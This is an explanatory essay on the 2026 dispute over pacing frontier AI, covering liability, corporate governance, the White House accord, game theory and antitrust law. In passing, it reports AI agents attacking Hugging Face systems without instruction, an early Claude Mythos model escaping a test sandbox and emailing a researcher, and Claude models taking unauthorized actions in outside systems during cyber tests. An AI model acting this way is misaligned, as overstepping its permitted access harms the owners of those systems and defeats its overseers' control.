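# Whether frontier AI developers need government permission to slow down, and whether product liability could take its place

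## The dispute of September 2026 and the terms it turns on

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on these companies to slow the rate at which their models improve, and said governments would have to help. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that the companies could slow down whenever they liked. He objected to two things he thought they wanted in return. One was an antitrust waiver, a legal exemption or assurance that lets competitors make an agreement that competition law might otherwise forbid. The other was an approval process, a legal rule that bars a developer from taking a given step until a public body, or an assessor that body recognises, has cleared it. In Sacks's view, the companies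 already have enough reason to be careful, because product liability law makes the makers and sellers of defective products pay for the harm those products cause.

### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's reply

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that, since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build the next generation of models, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

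Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take the time to align them, that is, to make them reliably do what people intend. Outside evaluators would confirm that the companies had done so. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weaker models of that time. He argued that with current models, even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

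The plan has three steps, which Amodei did not insist on taking in order. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside "embedded evaluators", from an organisation such as the model tester METR, the same kind of continuing access as employees. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this immediately and unilaterally, and Amodei called on governments to require other developers to match it. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate to set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

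The essay came out on Saturday 12 September. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reported that two other heads of AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's concerns on social media within hours. Altman also told *Fortune* that he would put off OpenAI's stock-market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Trump rejected the warnings on Sunday. He blamed them on "negative forces" and told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because he thought China would pull ahead, and said he would rather the companies took the lead in making AI safer.

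Sacks responded on X the same Sunday. He co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar" until March. Unlike Trump, he did not object to a slowdown. He wrote that he could not see what the companies saw in their labs, and that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, he supported a decision to be responsible. But he said they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes more of the post, in which Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is for them to agree not to build it. He said they should not ask for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also doubted METR's independence. Sacks also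 told the companies to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", a sentence Josh Marshall highlighted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*.

Sacks also wrote in the post that the companies' motives were not purely altruistic, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. In the days that followed, he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that he also suggested somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had set off the new interest in reform.

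### Permission to refrain, to agree and to proceed

In this dispute, "permission" can mean permission to refrain from a step, to agree with rivals on a common limit, or to proceed.

Sacks is right that a developer does not need the government's permission to leave a model untrained or unsold, and the companies' conduct supports him. Anthropic promised access to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that it later pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Amodei's plan is consistent with this, since it describes the evaluator step as one Anthropic would take by itself.

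Whether developers need permission to agree with rivals is a harder question. If Anthropic and OpenAI promise each other to hold back their next models, their customers lose some of the competition that brings better products sooner, and antitrust law exists to prevent that sort of loss. Sacks's own remedy raises this problem, because he told two competitors to "agree" not to build superintelligence. Neither needs a waiver if he meant that each should decide for itself, but a bargain between them may be exactly the kind of agreement for which their lawyers would want one. Lawyers differ on how much room the companies have. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm V&E says he thinks they can do more collective safety work under existing law than the argument over a waiver suggests.

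A developer can slow down without an approval process, but it might want one because the process would also bind its rivals, including those that would never slow down voluntarily. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that they "need" such a process. He was right about any one company's own conduct, but the proposal is meant to govern everyone else's. Amodei had wanted something similar before September. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered his call in June for a government power to stop dangerous models.

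So the remaining dispute is about agreements between competitors and about compulsory clearance. Both issues depend on which step a company would hold back from.

### Where a developer can stop

The earliest place is training. The company runs very large computations over text and other data, which engineers call pre-training, and then trains the result further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Staff can then use the model internally, and much of that use now consists of writing code and running experiments for the next model. The company may then give limited access to chosen outsiders, such as testers or a few large customers. General release comes last, when anyone can use the model through an app or connect their own software to it. Some companies also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that people can run it on their own machines. A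 company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

Anthropic's six-week delay came at the training stage, and its later release dates held back finished models. Amodei has proposed a "speed limit" on internal use, the stage between training and release, under which a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that a 14-day version already operates inside Anthropic.

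A company that limits only which models it releases can still create risks with the models it keeps internal. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased versions of its Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. VandeHei and Allen also cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

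### Rules before harm and liability after it

An approval process works before anyone is harmed. A developer must wait to proceed with a model until someone else has judged its evidence, as drug makers do with new drugs. This delays every product, including harmless ones, and it works only if the regulator can spot danger in advance. Liability works afterwards, when a court examines an injury and decides who pays. It can still change behaviour earlier, because a company that foresees having to pay damages has a reason to avoid them, and Sacks's argument depends on companies having that foresight.

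The two men do not always mean the same thing by the legal terms they use. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money damages. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, causing equipment to fail and patients to be harmed. If the patients sue the developer for negligence, they must show that it failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by skipping a test that a careful company would have run, and that this failure caused their injuries. Under strict liability, the developer could owe them damages even if it had taken every sensible precaution. Product liability law requires manufacturers and sellers to pay for harm from defective products. A plaintiff can sue the manufacturer for negligence, but in many states can also win by proving that the product was defective and that the defect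 caused the harm, however careful the manufacturer was.

The hospital example leaves open whether a court would treat the model as a product, and whether the criminal's act would relieve the developer of liability. EU legislation addresses the first question. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 EU rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability.

### The case for common limits and the case for liability

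Amodei argues that competition can turn into a race to the bottom. A developer that slows alone loses customers and revenue, and if its rivals carry on, a less careful company will build the dangerous model anyway. Each developer may therefore keep up a speed that none would choose for the industry. A common limit removes the disadvantage of slowing down, which is why Amodei could claim that coordinated pacing would gain time without developers losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. Embedded evaluators matter to the argument because no company will keep to a limit for long if it cannot tell whether the others are doing the same.

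People on this side can see value in lawsuits and still argue that some harms may be too large for any company to pay for, and that a judgment comes years after the event. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that litigation can take a decade or more. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, published four days after Sacks's post, Marcus (2026) accused Sacks of using a good case for liability as if it were a case against regulation. Aviation is subject to both liability and regulation. Marcus quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former director of the National AI Office, who observed that cars, drugs and financial services are also subject to both, with government standards, verification and incident investigation alongside liability.

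The best argument for Sacks's position is that developers know their models better than any official does. Sacks himself admitted that he could not see inside the labs. If a company must pay for the harm its model causes, it has a reason to use what it knows, and it can choose whichever precaution works best for the money, such as a longer test, a narrower release or a delay. A regulator would have to guess which to require. On this reading, the executives' new caution suggests that the threat of liability already works. Marshall, who is no admirer of Sacks, thinks liability is a key issue because he sees the record of the large technology companies as one of externalities, costs that a business causes and other people bear. An approval process could weaken the threat of liability if a company could use its approval as a defense in a lawsuit.

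Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms steer the rules, or the regulator, for their own benefit. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch, and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. In September 2026 he complained that AI executives who warned of the end of the world wanted an antitrust exemption as a reward.

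Critics well outside Sacks's camp share the suspicion. The law professor Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), accused the companies of seeking their own regulator, immunity from the laws against collusion, and preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, said the wish to slow down may be sincere but that a slowdown would also be strategically useful to the leading labs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was about to sell shares to the public.

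Karpf's remedy, though, is the opposite of Sacks's. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish the bank. If he is right, Amodei asked too little of the state when he proposed a voluntary first step. Suspicion of the companies' motives therefore does not settle which policy is better, and a rule that suits Anthropic might still reduce the danger.

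### The position in December 2026

The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but by the start of December Congress had passed no new law on pacing. On Monday 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, the leading developers made new public statements within hours of each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable and outlined five principles for legislation. He now openly called for developers to need government permission to proceed. VandeHei and Allen report that he wants the government to have authority to block training or releases, and they quote his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Such a law would also reduce the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have less need to negotiate with one another.

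In a memo published the same day, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with each developer proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Even so, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. The proposals' prospects may change in January, when, as Parekh notes, Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

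Amodei also answered Sacks on liability, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wrote that AI regulation should not replace or weaken tort liability, and that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from lawsuits, but that liability alone will not ensure safety. He thus rejects an approval process that "supersedes product liability". He wants companies to answer for harm "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", in proportion to their fault, which is the language of negligence. But he also speaks of keeping existing product liability rules, and strict liability for a defective product can apply even to a developer that took reasonable care. It is therefore unclear whether he would hold such a developer liable.

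Sacks called the new plan obvious "regulatory capture". He wrote that the big labs can absorb its fixed costs, especially when their product is a single family of models, but that the plan does not work for the many small custom models businesses are now building. The strength of this objection depends on whom the law would cover. Amodei directs his proposals at frontier companies, and a threshold that exempted small models would spare their makers the expense. But it would also exempt models that have long worried AI safety advocates because anyone can download them and customise them until few of their guardrails remain.

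## What one developer can hold back on its own authority

No general rule of US law obliges a company to train an AI model, or to release one it has trained. A frontier developer can keep a finished model on its own servers, and a customer who hoped to buy it has no claim. State statutes on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, impose duties on companies that develop powerful models but do not require anyone to develop them. Sacks is therefore right about the starting point. The constraints on a developer come from its shareholders, its contracts and, in unusual circumstances, the federal government.

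### Directors, investors and contracts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Delaware as the company's state of incorporation, so Delaware law sets its directors' duties. Courts there review most board decisions under the business judgment rule, presuming that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. A shareholder who objected to a six-week delay would have to overcome that presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest. Otherwise, the judge would not consider whether the delay was too long. A board that postponed a model because thieves might steal it, or because an accident might drive customers away, could easily defend its decision.

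The rule has a limit for ordinary corporations. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a measure that Craigslist's controlling shareholders had used to protect the site's public-service culture from a minority shareholder. The court would not accept a policy that openly refused to pursue shareholder value. An ordinary corporation such as Alphabet, Google's parent, would therefore do better to justify a long delay by its own long-term interests than by humanity's.

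Anthropic has more room to slow down because it is a public benefit corporation. As Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains, it must weigh its shareholders' interests against its stated public purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Delaware statute also requires directors to consider the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Directors satisfy this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if at least one person of sound judgment would approve it. At a listed company, shareholders can sue to enforce the balance only if they together own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less. These rules protect the board whether it slows down or decides that humanity is better off if the company races.

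Investors who cannot win in court might try to replace the directors, but that would be difficult at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to represent its mission in governance. New shareholders therefore have little power to hurry or restrain the founders.

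Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and a listed company also has to be careful about what it tells investors. Under US securities law, it must file regular reports and must not mislead people who trade its shares, but it doesn't have to announce every change of plan at once. If Anthropic had promised investors a model by spring and then quietly postponed the training, it could be sued over the promise, though not over the delay itself. It had at least warned buyers in general terms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the filing describes possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

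When Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would postpone its next training run, the company's shares rose roughly 7% at the opening (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year's delay. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to expect more pressure from public shareholders than from private ones. He tied the postponement of OpenAI's listing to its ability to "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

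Contracts can make restraint expensive. A developer that withdraws a model may owe damages to customers to whom it promised access, although courts usually would not order it to keep providing the model. Anthropic avoided this problem by leaving its current models on sale. Its contracts for computing power may matter more. Mowshowitz puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Anthropic needs revenue to pay for them. It can still afford a short delay. It had $131 billion on hand when it filed, and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, puts the proceeds of the share sale at another $81 billion.

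The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the closest thing to a federal power to compel production. It lets the President require companies to accept orders needed for the national defense and to fill them before other work. The government might use it to demand an existing model for the military. An order to train a more capable model, or to release one to the public, would be much harder to justify under the act, and no court has settled whether the act allows it.

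The government can also apply pressure as a customer. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. Washington overrode Anthropic's decision about a release only once in 2026, and it did so to restrict access. On 12 June the White House barred foreign nationals from using two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to switch both off for every customer.

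### What developers have held back

Developers were withholding models well before the present dispute. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Jack Clark, the OpenAI policy director who explained that decision, later co-wrote Anthropic's argument for slowing frontier AI development.

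Anthropic needed nobody's permission to commit to pausing in advance, or to drop that commitment later. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with what Semafor called "more flexible responses". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the revised policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*,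 no major AI company then had a binding public commitment to halt if safety fell behind.

Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced that it was holding back a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model too dangerous for general release because in testing it had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. An early version had also escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and emailed the researcher in charge. The company gave about 50 vetted cybersecurity partners access for defensive use. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The Next Web reports that Fable 5 topped every major benchmark at its release, so no rival had overtaken Anthropic during the nine-week delay. But Anthropic had restricted only public access, and had not stopped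 work on the technology.

A few days before that release, Anthropic called on the leading laboratories to agree on a temporary pause or at least a slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic would pause only if its competitors verifiably did the same. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the critic Giansiracusa gave the idea "zero chance" and said that Elon Musk would never slow down. Three months later Musk endorsed Amodei's concerns, though this did not amount to slowing down.

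The summer's pauses followed accidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had taken unauthorized actions in outside systems during three cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company then required outside testers to suspend cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. For several weeks it also closed its riskier environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. By 1 September it had restarted most of this work under new safeguards. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier,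 not just ad hoc decisions".

Amodei's September essay did not lead to an immediate delay. Four days after it appeared, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that nobody involved had named an upcoming model that would be delayed as a result. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, lists the releases that followed: Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

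Only the second essay, on 30 November, named work that Anthropic would delay. The company moved the start of pre-training back by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the next model's alignment and better protect its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited internal use of one model until it finished more tests. It was moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems.

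The delay was partial. Anthropic continued smaller research runs, which Amodei said would recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google kept updating their models frequently. Outsiders also had trouble judging how much Anthropic had given up. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished a round of pre-training and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would probably expose a sham. That is a reasonable guess, but a weak basis for a competitor to decide to slow down too.

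### The White House accord

The nearest thing to a common standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with executives from six companies: Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general. The text is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

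The signatories committed to four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
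4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. A signatory could meet every commitment and still train its next model as soon as the chips arrived. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. If a signatory told customers it had controls that did not exist, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue it for deception, but the offense would be the false statement rather than the missing control.

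Basu reports that Sacks saw the document as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

### Why a company that can slow down may not

Suppose two companies, A and B, lead the field, and each must choose to slow down or race. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a company, counting both its profits and its safety. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

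| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 8 each | A gets 2, B gets 10 (or 7) |
| **A races** | A gets 10 (or 7), B gets 2 | 4 each |

In the first case, a lone racer gets 10. If B slows, A gets 8 by slowing and 10 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by slowing and 4 by racing. Racing is better by 2 whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 4 each, although each could have had 8 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Inspectors alone would not solve it, because A would race even if it knew that B had slowed.

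Now suppose a lone racer gets only 7, perhaps because racing is dangerous for the racer too. A then does better to slow if B slows, since 8 is more than 7, but still does better to race if B races. A's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to slow. If that probability is *p*, slowing gives A an average of 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 6*p*, and racing gives 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 3*p*. Slowing is better when *p* is above two-thirds. An outside evaluator who can inspect both companies could raise each one's confidence that the other will slow past that point, and once both have slowed, neither gains by going back to racing alone.

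Repeated choices can help in the harder case. If A and B face the same decision again and again, and each can see what the other did, each can threaten to race from then on if the other cheats. With these numbers the threat works even when a lone racer gets 10, as long as each company values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But recursive self-improvement might let a company gain a permanent lead by racing once, leaving no next round in which to punish it. A cost imposed from outside is more dependable. A fine for skipping a required approval, or an expected bill for damages, makes slowing the better choice whatever the rival does, as long as it takes more than 2 from a company whenever it races.

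Most of the companies' conduct fits the case in which a lone racer gets 10. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment because competitors were moving ahead. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it claims it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also concludes that, apart from embedding evaluators, Anthropic will not pace the frontier unless the whole industry does. The companies' public support for pacing does not show which case they are in, because both slowing beats both racing in either one. An executive could sincerely ask for a common slowdown and still intend to race if the others slowed first.

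Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to build the next is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If so, a company that waited 90 days alone after each new model could use up most of its lead.

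Some evidence supports the gentler case. Anthropic lost no ground by withholding Mythos for nine weeks, and its shares rose when it delayed training. Someone who thinks a reckless race could end in catastrophe should also score the lone racer well below 10, because the racer would suffer the catastrophe too. Short delays therefore look bearable for one company. For a slowdown of many months, the evidence favors the prisoner's dilemma, though not conclusively, because nobody has seen what a leading developer does when it knows its rivals have stopped.

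Some critics consider the calculation irrelevant. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that humans would lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude. Delaying each generation by fourteen days would then postpone that loss by 84 days. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. He belongs to a camp that calls its position "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

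Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, used numbers to argue against stopping alone. If a careful company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well in its own hands and a 60% chance in a rival's, then by stopping it lowers the world's chances by 20 percentage points. The argument depends on the company's opinion of itself, and several competitors may each believe that they are the careful one. It also assumes that a dramatic stop would change nobody else's behavior, which Häggström's side disputes. The calculation would look quite different if one company's stop moved Congress to act.

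### The race to the top

Amodei believes that a company can change how its competitors behave by adopting a responsible practice, which they then copy because employees, customers and journalists begin to ask for it. He calls this a "race to the top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the example, this pressure would raise the reward for slowing and lower the reward for racing.

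The mechanism has had successes. GovAI notes that voluntary safety frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. On 12 September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access, and 17 days later six companies signed an accord that included outside evaluation. The timing is what Amodei's theory would predict, though it does not prove that the promise led to the accord.

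Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and that a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race toward superintelligence as well as one toward better safety practices. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate.

Other critics doubt that companies should set the terms at all. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is concerned that the laboratories' decisions should serve the public interest. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He compares evaluators who work without government backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to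 check its client Enron before both collapsed. He adds that evaluators who earn far less than the engineers beside them will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs.

Karpf's prediction fits what happened to the pause commitment in February 2026. Developers have mostly copied one another's frameworks, audits and reports, which are a small burden compared with losing a lead. They have copied long delays much less readily.

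## Joint slowdowns and antitrust law

Companies unwilling to match one another's long delays could agree to delay together, but antitrust law may forbid the agreement. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object that the companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

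### How a court applies section 1

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade somehow, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must first prove that separate companies made an agreement. The judge then decides which of two tests to apply.

An illegal agreement between companies does not have to be in writing. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and asked them to make rival cinemas charge a minimum price. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court held that the trial judge could infer an agreement among them. But similar behavior alone is not enough to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court threw out a suit against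 telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each could have had its own reasons for doing so.

The AI subscribers rely mainly on Altman, Musk and Hassabis's public endorsements of Amodei's essay on 12 September, the day it appeared. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This evidence looks thin, because the essay set no common date or limit for the others to accept, and Anthropic released four more models in the next two months. Private messages in which two of the executives agreed on a schedule would make a much stronger case.

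Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning they condemn the agreement without hearing the defendants' reasons. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually fall under this rule. The Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that such agreements are very likely to harm competition. That case concerned limits on televised college football, and the Court didn't apply the per se rule because teams cannot stage a contest without agreeing on some rules. But it still struck down the limits.

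Most other agreements come under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making possible a product that none could offer alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit, or that the harm outweighs the benefit. Defendants win most cases under this test, though a case can take years.

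The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring civil cases. A company that loses a private suit normally pays three times the damage it caused. Only the Justice Department can prosecute violations as crimes.

### Why a joint delay looks like a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that raise their profits by agreeing not to compete. Oil producers can do this by pumping less oil, and AI developers could do it by improving their models more slowly. Suppose two developers each spend $20 billion a year on training, mainly to win customers from each other, and end every year with the same customers as before. If they agree to skip a year, each saves $20 billion and keeps its customers, who pay the same price for an older model. A slowdown can therefore hurt customers without raising prices, and it hurts them just as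 much if the developers sincerely wanted the year for safety work. The gain from mutual restraint that made a slowdown attractive in the earlier payoff example also makes cartels attractive.

Car makers have twice faced accusations of this kind over pollution controls. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the leading American manufacturers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduces exhaust fumes, and they settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The comparison with AI is imperfect because AI developers would say they were slowing a dangerous technology, whereas the car makers held back one that protected the public. But both cases show that authorities will pursue an agreement to slow research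 even if it doesn't fix prices.

The EU treaty's ban on anticompetitive agreements expressly covers those that limit "technical development". The treaty makes an exception for agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. A waiver from Congress would not protect a company from the European Commission.

### Safety as a justification

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and design dangerous structures. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition was dangerous. The Court reasoned similarly in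 1986 about dentists who jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, supposedly to protect patients from bad decisions about their care. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court said that people who want an exception for a social goal should ask Congress.

Lower courts have sometimes been more flexible. In 1979 a federal appeals court upheld a National Hockey League rule against players who were blind in one eye, because the rule was mainly about safety and barely affected competition. In 1993 another appeals court told a trial judge to consider the social benefits of an agreement among universities on financial aid, such as the access it gave poorer students. Courts might therefore uphold a safety agreement that does customers little harm.

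*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might also view a monitored pause more favorably if it begins only when a model fails a test. The risks from frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not the developers' customers. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Supreme Court still rejected the engineers' defense.

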